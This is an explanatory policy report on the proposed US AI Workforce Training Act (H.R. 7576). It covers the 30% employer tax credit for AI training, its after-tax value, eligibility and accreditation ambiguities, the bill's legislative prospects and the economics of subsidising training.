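# The AI Workforce Training Act: a proposed US tax credit for training employees in AI

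## What is the AI Workforce Training Act, and where does it stand?

The AI Workforce Training Act (H.R. 7576) is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would give employers a federal tax credit worth 30% of what they spend on training employees in artificial intelligence, up to $2,500 per employee per year. It would also have three federal departments advertise the credit to businesses. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the bill in February 2026. It is still a proposal, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027.

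### Credits, deductions and deadweight

American employers can already deduct most of what they spend on training their staff, much as they deduct wages or rent. The Act would add a tax credit, but a company couldn't claim both the credit and the deduction on the same dollars. A credit is worth more than a deduction because it reduces the tax a company owes rather than its taxable income. At the 21% federal corporate rate, a $100 deduction saves a company $21, while a $100 credit saves it the full $100.

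The credit would also be nonrefundable, meaning that it could reduce a company's tax bill but would not be paid out in cash to a company that owes nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) does this by adding the credit to the general business credit in section 38 of the tax code. The general business credit is a group of federal business tax credits that share one annual limit, which depends on how much tax the company owes. Suppose a company owes $1,000 and has earned $3,000 in credits. The government doesn't pay it the other $2,000, but the company can generally use the leftover credit against its tax in other years. A profitable firm would therefore benefit soon, while a start-up running at a loss might wait years.

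The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, classes the credit as a tax expenditure with no direct appropriation. This means the government would give up revenue through a special tax provision rather than spend money that Congress sets aside each year. The text sets no limit on the total and no expiry date for the credit, so the cost would be whatever employers were entitled to claim.

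What the public would get for that money depends mostly on deadweight, the part of a subsidy that pays for training that would have happened without it. Suppose a company plans to send eight employees on a course that costs $1,000 per person, and the credit leads it to send ten. It spends $10,000 and claims 30% of that, or $3,000. Only two of the ten places result from the credit, so $2,400 of the claim is deadweight, and the government has given up $3,000 for $2,000 of extra training. If the company had planned to send only two people and the credit led it to send ten, the same $3,000 would have produced $8,000 of extra training.

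The two claims are identical on paper. An auditor can check that a course took place and what it cost, but cannot tell from an invoice whether the company would have bought it anyway. Every training subsidy has this problem to some degree, but it is acute here because the bill would credit all qualifying spending, including whatever a company had budgeted before it heard of the credit.

(Economists also talk about "deadweight loss", which is something else: the value that disappears when a tax discourages a worthwhile trade. Deadweight in a training subsidy does not disappear. It goes to the employer, and the eight employees may well have had an excellent course. The tax money just didn't cause it.)

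### From draft to introduction

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2025) is a draft of the bill stamped 18 December 2025. It names only Gottheimer and leaves the bill number and committee blank. Its provisions match those of the version he and Lawler introduced eight weeks later, including an awkward cross-reference in the clause on wages.

The bill was formally introduced on 13 February 2026. The House referred it the same day to its Committee on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Gottheimer publicly announced the bill on Wednesday 18 February. Fox Business, in *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, mistakenly give that Wednesday as the date of introduction.

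Josh Gottheimer has sat in the House since 2017 and once worked as a strategist at Microsoft. In his office's announcement, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), he argued mainly that AI is already changing work and that "we can't let the American worker get left behind". He expected the training to raise productivity and help the United States stay ahead in AI.

In the same announcement, Mike Lawler spoke of preparing workers for "the high-paying tech jobs of tomorrow". Two days later, his office put more emphasis on protection in *Lawler, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Effort to Empower Workers* (2026), describing the bill as a way to safeguard workers and businesses from displacement by AI.

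The credit fits some of these aims better than others. It fits the productivity argument reasonably well, since an employer who pays for a course presumably wants its staff to do their present jobs better. It fits the displacement argument less well, because it covers training only for a company's own employees. Someone who has already lost a job to automation would get nothing from it until another employer hired them. A company could also claim the credit and still lay off the people it trained or cut other jobs. Training might protect workers by making them more useful, but neither sponsor's announcement offers evidence that it does. Neither gives a figure for how much AI training employers already buy, which is needed to estimate deadweight.

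The announcement also introduces Gottheimer as co-chair of the "House Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Innovation Economy". Despite its name, the commission is a Democratic Party body, not an official House one. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, set it up in December 2025 to develop the party's AI policy. Unlike a House committee such as Ways and Means, it cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor. Gottheimer still held the post on 4 September, when his office used the title in *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education* (2026). The role gives him a say in what Democrats propose on AI, but this bill gains no formal standing from it.

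### The outreach campaign

The second half of the bill is short and has drawn less attention, although FedScoop put it in the headline of *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* (2026). Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Departments of the Treasury, Labor and Commerce would have to develop and run a joint campaign telling businesses about the credit. Under the House text, the campaign would include published information, webinars, and materials in several languages. The departments would distribute these through trade associations, small business development centers (federally backed advice offices) and workforce boards, the local bodies that oversee public job-training money. With no new appropriation, the departments would presumably have to pay for the campaign from their existing budgets.

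A campaign like this is reasonable because employers won't change their plans for a credit they have never heard of, and a firm with twelve staff and no tax department is more likely to miss it than a large corporation. Josh Gottheimer's office singled out small businesses as the campaign's audience. If large firms claim the credit for training they already run while small firms never learn it exists, deadweight will be high. Good outreach could reduce it somewhat.

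The reporting rules are weaker. The three departments would report to Congress within 360 days of enactment and every year after that, but only on the campaign and "any measurable outcomes of such campaign". A count of webinar attendance would satisfy that, and a count of companies claiming the credit probably would too. The bill doesn't require anyone to find out whether employees learned anything or earned more afterwards, or whether their employers trained more people than they otherwise would have.

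Counting claims could even be misleading. If a campaign prompted thousands of companies to claim for courses they had already booked, it would look like a success in the annual report although it had led to no additional training. To tell whether training had increased, the departments would need to know what claimants spent on it before the credit existed, or compare them with similar companies that did not claim. The bill requires neither, though the Treasury could perhaps choose to collect some of this information under its general power to write regulations for the credit.

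### Status in December 2026

The bill gained little support in its first months. Lawler cosponsored it on the day it was introduced, and Al Green, a Texas Democrat, joined on 17 March, according to the *AI Workforce Training Act* page on the bill-tracking service PRIA. By early July, the American Action Forum listed three cosponsors and no companion bill in the Senate. Gottheimer, Lawler and Green all sit on the Financial Services Committee, but none of them sits on Ways and Means, which decides whether the bill advances.

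The Ways and Means Committee does not seem to have taken up the bill. In late June, *Contact Congress about H.R. 7576*, a page on the advocacy site Modern Action, still listed the February referral as the latest action. The Congressional Budget Office must estimate a bill's cost only after a full committee approves it and reports it to the House. Ways and Means had not done so, so no official estimate of the credit's cost was required yet.

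There is also no sign that the credit has been included in a larger bill. The American Leadership in AI Act, a broad package from California Democrat Ted Lieu, includes a 50% credit for training employees in cybersecurity, but the American Action Forum's summary of the package mentions no credit for AI training.

These entries all date from the first half of the summer, so the bill may since have gained another cosponsor or had a committee hearing. It will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. From early December, that leaves about four weeks for the House, the Senate and the president all to act. If the credit did pass, it would most likely be as a few pages in a larger year-end package.

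The credit would apply to tax years beginning after 31 December 2025, so if the bill passed that late, companies could claim for courses they had bought throughout 2026, when no such credit existed. A few might have trained extra people in the hope that the bill would pass, but it is unlikely that many did. Almost all of the first year's credits would therefore go towards training that companies would have bought anyway.

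More likely, the bill will die and someone will reintroduce it with a new number and no cosponsors carried over. Gottheimer can do that himself, since he won re-election in November with about 63% of the vote, but Lawler lost his seat to the Democrat Cait Conley, as CBS News reported in *GOP Rep. Mike Lawler defeated in New York battleground district* (2026) and WAMC in *Democrat Conley flips New York's 17th Congressional District* (2026).

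A second attempt would start from a better position in some ways. Democrats will hold at least 224 seats in the House and 53 in the Senate, according to *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (Shutt and Figueroa, 2026). Gottheimer will be in the majority, a Democrat will chair Ways and Means, and Jeffries, who created the AI commission, is the expected Speaker. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A tax credit can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but it would still need the signature of President Trump, who responded to the election results by posting a picture of a red cap with the word "VETO" on it. Gottheimer will have to find another Republican partner, and probably many Republican votes.

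## How much would an employer receive?

The credit would add to existing tax breaks that already cover most workplace training. A corporation paying the 21% federal tax rate would gain about 24 cents per dollar of qualifying spending, although the credit's headline rate is 30%.

### What the tax code already allows

Employers can already deduct training costs under section 162 of the tax code, which covers ordinary and necessary business expenses. These generally include course fees and the wages staff earn while attending. If a corporation spends $5,000 on training, the deduction saves it $1,050 in tax, so the training costs it $3,950. This isn't much of a subsidy, because the company pays tax on its profit, and training is one of the costs it subtracts to calculate that profit.

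Employees get a tax break as well. An employer normally has to count the value of a benefit as pay, and the employee owes tax on it. Section 132 makes an exception for working condition fringe benefits, which are things an employee needs in order to do the job. Job-related education can qualify, with no dollar limit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) added a note about AI to its *Publication 15-B (2026), Employer's Tax Guide to Fringe Benefits*, which says that AI literacy and skills programs may be tax-free if they maintain or improve the skills employees use in their current jobs. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Releases Draft 2026 Guide to Fringe Benefits* (2025) pointed out that other job-related education already gets similar treatment, so the note looks more like a reminder than a new tax break.

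Section 132 doesn't cover training that an employee needs to meet the minimum requirements of their present occupation, or that is part of a program of study that would qualify them for a new one. The training must also relate to the employer's own business, as Groom Law Group's *IRS revises FAQs on educational assistance programs* explains, so a course that helped only with an employee's side business wouldn't count.

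Section 127 fills part of this gap. An employer with a written educational assistance program can give each employee up to $5,250 of education a year tax-free, and the course usually doesn't have to relate to the job. The program can't favor highly paid staff. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *IRS Updates FAQs on Educational Assistance Programs* (2026), notes that the $5,250 will rise with inflation after 2026 and that employees can't carry unused amounts into another year.

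Suppose an employer pays $8,000 for a program that would qualify its bookkeeper as a machine learning engineer. Section 132 doesn't make the payment tax-free for her, because the program trains her for a new occupation. Section 127 makes $5,250 of it tax-free if the employer has a written plan, and the other $2,750 counts as pay. If she is in the 22% tax bracket, she owes $605 in federal income tax on that amount, plus payroll tax.

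The AI Workforce Training Act would not change any of this. Its ban on double benefits applies to credits and deductions, and an exclusion from an employee's pay is neither. But the bill has no current-job test of its own, so the bookkeeper's employer could claim a $2,400 credit for the same program if it met the bill's other conditions, while the bookkeeper would still owe tax. This is a bit awkward because the bill's sponsors promote it partly as protection for workers whose jobs are at risk.

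### A worked example

Suppose a corporation spends $3,000 on an AI course for one employee and pays her $2,000 in wages for the week she attends. The bill would count both, so the credit would be 30% of $5,000, or $1,500. The company would then have to reduce its deduction by the same amount.

| | Today | With the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Credit | $0 | $1,500 |
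| Deduction | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Tax saving from the deduction, at 21% | $1,050 | $735 |
| Cost to the company after tax | $3,950 | $2,765 |

The credit is worth $1,500, but the smaller deduction adds $315 to the company's tax bill. The company ends up $1,185 better off, which is 23.7% of what it spent.

More generally, if *c* is the credit rate and *t* is the company's tax rate, the net gain on each dollar of training is *c* × (1 − *t*). Here that is 0.30 × 0.79, or 0.237. An employer could reasonably think of the credit as 30% off the after-tax price, whatever its tax rate. In this example, the $1,185 gain is 30% of the $3,950 that the training costs the company today.

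The dollar gain depends on the taxpayer's rate. Many smaller businesses report their profits on their owners' personal returns instead of paying corporate tax, and federal rates on those returns run from 10% to 37%. Owners in higher brackets gain less because losing part of the deduction costs them more. Leaving aside state taxes and other deductions, an owner in the 37% bracket would gain $945 from the same $5,000 of training, and an owner in the 12% bracket would gain $1,320.

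This depends on the wording of the ban on double benefits. Under the U.S. House text, the company loses other tax breaks on its training only "to the extent of the amount of such credit". If the drafters had instead denied the deduction on the whole $5,000, the company would have gained a $1,500 credit but lost $1,050 in tax savings from the deduction. The remaining $450, or 9% of its spending, would probably have given it little reason to claim the credit.

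The same phrase applies to other credits, so a company could apparently claim a second federal credit on the remaining $3,500 if one covered the same wages. Another rule covers training costs that a company has to write off over several years, such as software it builds for an in-house course. If the software cost $100,000 and earned a $30,000 credit, the company could write off only $70,000.

### The $2,500 cap

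The 30% credit reaches its $2,500 cap when an employer spends $8,333 on training an employee. A corporation paying 21% tax could therefore gain at most $1,975 per person after tax. A two-day workshop would fall far short of the cap, but a long certificate program with several weeks of paid study time could exceed it.

The credit stops growing once an employer has spent $8,333 on an employee's training, so it gives the employer no reason to spend more. A company that already planned to spend $10,000 would collect the full $2,500 for training it would have bought anyway, and choosing a $20,000 program instead would not increase the credit.

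The cap resets each year, so a company could sometimes receive more by spreading the cost of training over two tax years. A company that paid for a $16,000 program in a single tax year would get $2,500. If it could split the cost evenly between two tax years, it would get $2,400 each year, or $4,800 in total.

The bill is less clear about how the cap would work when a company trains several people. A company's credit for the year "shall not exceed $2,500 for each employee" on whom it has spent qualifying money. That could mean a separate limit for each person, or one pooled limit equal to $2,500 times the number of people trained.

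Suppose a company spends $20,000 on one employee and $500 on another:

- With a separate limit for each person, the first employee would earn the company $2,500, because 30% of $20,000 is $6,000 and the cap cuts that down. The second would earn it $150. The total is $2,650.
- With a pooled limit, the company would take 30% of all $20,500, which is $6,150, and compare it with a limit of $5,000 for two people. The total is $5,000.

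Both are interpretations of the text, and there is no official guidance because the bill isn't law. If the company had spent $5,000 on each person, the credit would be $3,000 under either interpretation. The results differ only when a company spends a lot on some people and little on others.

The pooled limit seems to fit better grammatically, because the sentence restricts the company's total credit rather than the amount it can claim for any one employee. It would also be easier to run, because the company wouldn't have to work out how much it spent on each employee. A company that spends $60,000 writing a course for 30 staff can't really say how much of that went to each of them.

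But a pooled limit would be easy to exploit. A company that sends one executive on a $20,000 program and trains nobody else would have its credit limited to $2,500. If it also signed up two of her colleagues for a webinar at $50 each, its limit would rise to $7,500 and its credit to $6,030, so it would receive another $3,530 for spending another $100. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended this.

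The Treasury could probably deal with the problem in the regulations the bill requires it to write to prevent abuse. Congress could do so more simply by adding a few words to the bill.

The cap would also rise with inflation for tax years beginning after 2026. The increase for 2027 would probably be about 3%, judging by the standard deduction, the amount most households can subtract from their income before tax. *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026) reports that it rises from $32,200 to $33,200 for married couples in 2027. A similar increase would take the cap to roughly $2,580 and the spending needed to reach it to about $8,600. The tax code has a rounding rule for the standard deduction, but the bill has none for the cap, so employers would have to work with a cap in odd dollars and cents.

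### When a company's tax bill is too small

The examples so far assume the company owes enough tax to use its whole credit. The training credit would be part of the general business credit, so it would be subject to the annual limit in section 38(c) of the tax code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026), a corporation's general business credits can't exceed its net income tax minus 25% of the part of its net regular tax above $25,000. For a company that owes no minimum tax, both terms mean the tax it owes before these credits.

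A corporation that owes $100,000 in tax and has earned a $90,000 training credit could use $81,250 of the credit this year and would have $8,750 left over. Earning that credit would take $300,000 of spending on at least 36 people. The corporation owes $75,000 more than the $25,000 threshold, and it has to pay a quarter of that excess, $18,750, whatever credits it holds. A corporation that owed $25,000 or less could use credits to cover its whole tax bill.

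The limit covers all of a company's general business credits together. There are already 41 of them, and for corporations the research credit is the largest by cost. If the company in the example had also earned a $70,000 research credit that year, it could use only $11,250 of its training credit.

The research credit would go first because companies generally use credits from the same year in the order section 38(b) lists them, and the bill would add the training credit to the end of the list. A software company with large research credits might therefore get no benefit from the training credit for some time. But companies use leftover credits from earlier years before new ones, so an unused training credit would come ahead of the next year's research credit.

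People who own businesses directly face a stricter limit. Their credits can't reduce their tax below the tentative minimum tax, which is calculated separately with fewer tax breaks. Suppose the owner of a small firm owes $60,000 and has a tentative minimum tax of $50,000. She can use only $10,000 of credits this year, while a corporation with the same $60,000 tax bill could use $51,250. Congress has exempted several business credits from this limit, but the bill doesn't exempt the training credit. In addition, someone who invests in a business without helping to run it can generally use the credit only against tax on passive income from such investments.

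A business can generally carry an unused credit back one year and forward 20, according to the IRS's instructions for the form used to claim these credits (*Instructions for Form 3800 and Schedule A*). To carry it back, the business amends its earlier return or applies for a refund.

Employers couldn't use the carryback in the first year. Section 39 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Carryback and carryforward of unused credits*, bars companies from carrying a credit back to a year before that credit existed. If the bill became law with its current start date, the company couldn't use the $8,750 left over from 2026 to reduce its 2025 tax and would have to carry it forward to 2027. It could carry a credit left over from 2027 back to 2026.

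A start-up that earns the same $90,000 credit but makes a loss and owes no tax would get nothing for 2026. If it doesn't owe enough tax to use the credit until five years later, it would receive $90,000 then, without interest. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is worth about $70,500 today. A start-up that is short of cash would probably value it even less.

An unprofitable start-up might never receive the full amount. Many start-ups sell themselves to a larger company before they make a profit, and a change of ownership may limit the use of credits from earlier years, according to IRS instructions. If the start-up stays independent but unprofitable, any unused credit expires after 20 years. A company can deduct what is left of some business credits when they expire, but the bill doesn't extend this to the training credit.

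Congress has addressed this problem for some other tax credits. Companies can sell certain clean energy credits for cash, and some organizations that owe no tax can receive the value directly from the government. H.R. 7576 provides for neither, and it wouldn't let employers use the credit against payroll tax, which they owe even when they make a loss. So the credit would do least for young companies with little money to spare, although these may well be the ones that would book a course only if they got the $1,185. Established companies with steady profits could collect the credit soonest, and they are also more likely to have a training budget already.

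### Credits for training that has already happened

The credit would apply to tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. Gottheimer's office drafted the bill two weeks before 2026 began, so the start date wasn't originally meant to reward past spending. The date hasn't changed, although 2026 is almost over.

The cutoff depends on when a company's tax year starts rather than when the training takes place, which would produce some arbitrary results. For example, two corporations might each have bought the same $5,000 course on the same day in March 2026. If one uses the calendar year for tax, its 2026 tax year began on 1 January and it could claim the credit. If the other's tax year runs from October to September, its purchase fell in a year that began in October 2025, so it would get nothing. The first company would be $1,185 better off only because its tax year starts on a different date.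 It could even claim for a course it bought in January, before the bill was introduced.

It can be reasonable for a tax credit to start before its bill passes, because some employers would otherwise put off training until the credit began. But this only matters if employers think the bill is likely to pass, and H.R. 7576 has made so little progress that probably few companies are delaying training because of it.

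If Gottheimer reintroduces the bill in 2027, he can fix this by changing one date. If he keeps the old date and the bill passes, calendar-year companies could amend their 2026 returns and collect credits for courses their employees finished a year or more earlier.

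## Which training and which employers would qualify?

The credit would cover three kinds of "qualified expenses": the cost of sending employees to an accredited AI training program, their wages while they attend, and the cost of developing or providing AI training in-house. The bill's definition of these expenses leaves out several things an employer would want to know before claiming the credit, including what counts as AI.

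### Outside courses

The first category in the U.S. House of Representatives text is "any expenses required for the enrollment or attendance" of an employee at an "accredited artificial intelligence training program". That clearly includes course fees, and probably flights and hotel rooms if the employee can't attend without them. The employee doesn't have to finish the course or pass a test, so an employer could apparently claim the fee for someone who enrolled and never attended.

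The bill's examples of training are workshops, certificate programs, and courses on prompt engineering (writing instructions for an AI system), data literacy, machine learning fundamentals or AI ethics. A data literacy course, unlike the others, might teach staff to read charts and clean up spreadsheets without mentioning AI. It is unclear whether such a course would qualify just because data literacy is on the list.

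The bill does not define artificial intelligence, although its drafters could have used the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* uses the term broadly, applying it to "older rule-based systems" as well as machine learning and computer vision. Under that reading, a lesson on setting up rules to sort invoices might count as AI training.

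The bill also doesn't specify how much of a course has to concern AI. For a three-day, $1,800 course on accounting software that includes one afternoon on the software's AI assistant, the employer might get a credit of $540 for the whole course, $90 for the afternoon, or nothing.

### Who accredits AI courses?

The bill doesn't name an accreditor or require one that the U.S. Department of Education recognizes. Accreditation in the United States is voluntary and nongovernmental, according to the department's *Diploma Mills and Accreditation*. The department recognizes some accrediting agencies as reliable but doesn't accredit anyone itself.

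Accreditors mostly assess whole colleges or degree programs, while AI courses for employees often last a few hours or days. ABET, which accredits engineering and computing degrees, has been preparing new criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. According to CSAB (2026), which represents computing within ABET, the final vote was due on 6 November and the criteria would apply from fall 2027.

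ABET has also started reviewing short courses. Donna Reese, a member of the review service's steering committee, described short credentials as "often completely unregulated" in ABET's *Not all credentials are created equal*. The service has approved 23 courses so far, 13 of them from Purdue University. But ABET's *Recognition of Credentials* distinguishes this recognition from accreditation, "which applies to full degree programs". If the Treasury read "accredited" strictly, ABET's approval wouldn't be enough for any of the 23 to qualify.

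The Higher Learning Commission (HLC), a large college accreditor, has a similar scheme that it calls endorsement. It endorses companies that sell short courses, not the individual courses, according to HLC's *Short-term Credential Provider Endorsement*. HLC's *Directory of Endorsed Providers* lists only four companies, including Kaplan.

Some bodies accredit short training. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits certificate programs against a general standard, and the latest version includes changes on exam security and the use of AI (ANAB, 2025). ACCET, which the Department of Education has recognized as an accreditor since 1978, accepts corporate training departments. IACET accredits training providers rather than single courses. An employer could therefore find accredited AI training, but these schemes weren't designed for AI, and accreditation mostly shows that the provider runs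 the training properly, not that the lessons are up to date.

A loose reading would cause the opposite problem, because anyone can call a course accredited. The Colorado Department of Higher Education's *Degree/Diploma Mills and Accreditation Mills* warns students about this. Accreditation and marketing already overlap in AI training. For example, *The Importance of Accreditation in AI Training Programs*, published by AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, ends by inviting training companies to become the company's authorized partners.

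The same company, AI CERTs, has already used the bill to pitch its courses. Its article *New Federal AI Skills Tax Credit Could Make Enterprise Training Partnerships Irresistible* describes a $500,000 training program that could bring $150,000 in tax relief. An employer would have to train at least 60 people to get that much under the cap, and at the 21% tax rate, losing part of its deduction would reduce its gain to $118,500.

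Congress defined eligibility more carefully in 2025, when it let families use 529 plans (tax-favored education savings accounts) to pay for job credentials. ANSI's *Transformational Change in 529 Plans* describes how the law ties eligible credentials to particular accrediting bodies, and NYSaves' *2026 federal tax updates* names several of them, including the Institute for Credentialing Excellence. A one-line reference to that list in the AI Workforce Training Act would have given employers a usable test for which training qualifies.

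### Wages during training

The second category is the wages an employee earns while attending "a program, workshop, or course described in paragraph (1)". Paragraph (1) is the entire list of qualified expenses, which includes in-house training, so the clause, read literally, would cover wages during an in-house workshop.

But the drafters may have meant only the accredited programs in subparagraph (A), since "program, workshop, or course" closely follows that subparagraph's wording. The wage clause is part of paragraph (1), so its reference to that paragraph is partly circular, which also suggests a drafting error. The literal reading seems somewhat stronger, because an in-house session can be a workshop or a course. Still, a cautious tax adviser would probably want guidance before relying on it.

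The answer matters because staff time is often the largest cost of a short session. The bill uses the federal unemployment tax's definition of wages, but without the $7,000 limit on how much of each worker's annual pay counts. An hour of a higher-paid employee's time would therefore earn more credit than an hour of a lower-paid employee's time, until the employer reached the cap.

### In-house training

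The third category is "any expenses related to developing or providing in-house artificial intelligence training". It would presumably include trainers' pay, teaching materials and perhaps AI subscriptions that staff use in class. In-house training wouldn't have to be accredited.

The bill doesn't define in-house training. If the term covers classes taught by an outside consultant at the employer's office, an unaccredited training company could avoid the accreditation rule by sending an instructor there.

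Georgia's tax credit for retraining deals with this more fully. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, distinguishes courses on the employer's premises, or other approved premises, from courses at an outside school. The state's technical college system must approve both, and the employee must complete the course. AI training can qualify, according to *Georgia Retraining Tax Credit Eligibility for AI and New Technology Training* (2026), an accounting firm's guide.

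### The Labor Department's framework

On 13 February, the day Gottheimer introduced the bill, the Labor Department published its own account of what basic AI training should contain. The framework has five content areas:

- how AI systems work, including why they produce confident mistakes
- what people use them for at work
- how to give them clear instructions and context
- how to check their output for errors and gaps
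- how to use them responsibly, for example by keeping confidential data out of them

It recommends teaching these by having employees practice on tasks from their own jobs. It also recommends short units that trainers can replace easily, because new tools appear every few months. But ABET's recognition lasts three years and HLC's endorsement two, so a course could keep its accreditor's approval long after its examples had become useless.

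Hands-on practice can be hard to distinguish from ordinary work, which is a problem for a tax credit. The U.S. Department of Labor suggests that workers start by using an AI tool for routine tasks such as drafting emails or summarizing reports, then compare the results with their usual work. This may well be a good way to learn, but an employer could plausibly describe a lot of paid working time as training.

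The Department of Labor's AI literacy framework wouldn't determine which courses qualify for the credit. *The U.S. Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (Mack and Stockton, 2026), the notice that accompanied the framework, calls it voluntary guidance. The framework sets no minimum hours and lists no approved courses, and the bill doesn't mention it. It focuses on using AI, while Josh Gottheimer's office describes the credit as covering workers who "use, manage, and build AI systems".

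### Four examples

A university certificate looks like the easiest case. Purdue University's *Online AI microcredentials from Purdue first of their kind to earn ABET* describes online courses of about 15 hours each, including one on prompt engineering, which the bill lists by name. Purdue is an accredited university, but the course has only ABET's recognition. If the Treasury accepted the university's accreditation, the fee would qualify. So would the employee's wages if she studied during paid hours. At $40 an hour, 15 hours would add $180 to the credit. The course is self-paced, so her employer would need some record of when she studied.

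A software vendor's tutorial on its own AI product would probably not qualify as an outside course unless the vendor had it accredited. If the customer's own IT staff taught the same material, the costs could count as in-house training. Georgia's credit excludes training on mass-market software such as word processors and spreadsheets, except for people who support or teach it. The Georgia Department of Revenue's *Employer's Credit for Approved Employee Retraining* still lists that exclusion. H.R. 7576 has no similar exclusion.

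Vendors could also change their prices to take advantage of the credit. A vendor that charges $50,000 for software with free training could instead charge $40,000 for the software and $10,000 for training at the customer's office. If the Treasury counted the training as in-house, the customer could claim up to $3,000 without buying anything more.

A half-day in-house session on writing prompts fits the third category well. If 20 employees earning $40 an hour attend for four hours and the trainer costs $1,200, the trainer's cost alone would earn a credit of $360. The unclear cross-reference leaves open whether the employees' $3,200 in wages would also count. If they did, the credit would be $1,320, or $960 more.

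An engineer's machine learning course fits the bill's list of subjects, and an advanced course should qualify too, since the list only gives examples. But the course would have to be accredited. A respected specialist school without accreditation would earn the employer nothing, while a talk by an enthusiastic colleague could qualify. (How much workers gain from different kinds of course is a separate question.)

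If the engineer's course is accredited, costs $3,000 and takes 80 paid hours, and she earns $75 an hour, the fee and her wages for those hours come to $9,000 and her employer reaches the $2,500 cap. If a receptionist earning $20 an hour took the same course, the employer would get a $1,380 credit. The employer spends more to train the engineer, but the public also pays more to train someone who already has a high salary.

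### Employers and workers who would gain little

Charities, public schools and government agencies would get little or nothing, because most owe no income tax for the credit to reduce. The wage definition also excludes their employees' pay. Section 3306, in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, counts only pay for "employment", which doesn't include work for federal or state government or for charities. A charity that owes tax on a side business might be able to claim the credit for course fees, but apparently not for the wages of employees attending the course.

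That definition also affects some employers that the sponsors probably weren't thinking about. It leaves out most workers on small farms, people who work for a spouse who owns the business directly, and railroad workers, who have their own unemployment insurance system. Their employers could still claim the credit for fees, but not for wages.

The credit covers only an "employee of such taxpayer", which excludes contractors. A company couldn't claim for training a freelance designer, and the designer couldn't claim for her own training. A temporary worker employed by a staffing agency could qualify, but the agency would have to pay for the training. People who have been laid off have no employer to claim for them, although a company could claim for courses it gave staff during their notice period.

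The bill covers part-time and newly hired employees, whereas Georgia requires 25 hours a week and 16 weeks of continuous employment. The bill also doesn't require employees to work in the United States. An American company that directly employed programmers in another country could apparently claim the credit for their course fees, but generally not for their wages unless they were US citizens.

### Is the broad definition a mistake?

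The bill has no pay ceiling, no limit on company size, no requirement that workers earn a credential, no duty to keep them afterwards and no end date. Some rival bills set credential requirements or pay limits. There are decent reasons to leave such rules out, and the best is that they could exclude most of the training employers buy. For example, Workforce Pell, a federal grant for short job-training programs, requires 150 to 599 hours of instruction over 8 to 15 weeks, at an accredited institution and with approval from the state's governor, according to Whiteboard Advisors. Purdue's 15-hour course would be far too short to qualify.

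Approval also takes time and money. Georgia's technical college system allows 30 days for it, and ABET reviews short courses four times a year. HLC now charges training companies $15,000 to apply and then $5,000 a year, according to the James G. Martin Center, a higher-education think tank. A small training company would struggle to pay that, and a firm with twelve employees wouldn't seek accreditation for a morning session on chatbots. So it makes sense to exempt in-house training from accreditation.

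The danger is that companies could relabel ordinary costs as AI training to claim the credit. A company might add an AI module to its induction week and claim for the whole week, or put "AI" in the title of an old data course. This is worse for taxpayers than subsidizing AI training that companies would have provided anyway, because the relabelled spending may include hardly any AI training.

Clearer definitions would reduce this risk without making the credit much harder to use. Congress could define AI, name acceptable accreditors, settle the wage question and limit the credit for a mixed course to the part that concerns AI. None of these changes would require a small firm to seek approval in advance.

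The bill leaves this work to the Treasury, which "shall issue such regulations or other guidance as may be necessary or appropriate", including rules to prevent abuse. The Treasury could probably make all four changes and require attendance records. It would have more trouble adding a pay ceiling or a duty to retain workers, because nothing in the text supports either. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear law just because it is reasonable, although Congress can still expressly let an agency fill in details.

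These regulations have no deadline, but the outreach campaign has to start within 180 days. The Treasury could end up advertising the credit before deciding which courses qualify.

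## Why subsidise training that employers already have reason to buy?

An employer that trains its staff gets better work out of them, so it already has a reason to pay for training. The case for a subsidy is that training also benefits other people, such as the employees themselves or the next company to hire them, and the employer ignores those benefits when it decides what to buy. This argument is stronger for long AI courses, which can equip employees to leave, than for short ones, which quickly earn the employer its money back.

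### Who pays for skills that workers can take with them?

The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) distinguishes general training, which is also useful to other employers, from specific training, which is useful only to the employer that provides it. A doctor trained at one hospital can use the same skills at another, so that training is general.

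In a competitive labor market, other firms will offer a trained worker whatever her work is now worth. Her employer has to match them or lose her, so her pay rises by as much as the value of her output does. Because the whole gain from general training goes to the worker, her employer won't pay for it. She has good reason to pay for it herself, by accepting a lower wage while she learns. In Becker's notation, her wage during training is *W*₀ = *MP*₀ − *k*, where *MP*₀ is the value of what she produces in that period and *k* is what the firm spends on training her.

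Specific training, by contrast, teaches skills that other firms can't use and won't pay more for, so the employer can keep some of the gain and will bear some of the cost.

If Becker is right, there may be nothing for a subsidy to fix. Workers would buy the right amount of general training themselves by accepting lower pay, unless they couldn't afford to, and then better access to loans would be a more direct remedy. Few people need a loan to cover a couple of hundred dollars, so that exception looks weak for a half-day course on writing prompts. It applies better to a certificate program that takes several weeks.

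### Why firms pay anyway

In practice, employers often pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, give the example of American temporary staffing agencies, which paid to teach computer and typing skills to workers who were free to leave afterwards. German employers do this on a larger scale through apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and include an outside exam, so most of what apprentices learn is useful elsewhere. A 1991 German study estimated that an apprentice cost the employer an average of about 18,000 marks a year, after subtracting the value of the apprentice's work. Acemoglu and Pischke recalculated this using assumptions that made the cost as low as possible, and still found that firms with more than 500 employees paid about 7,500 marks.

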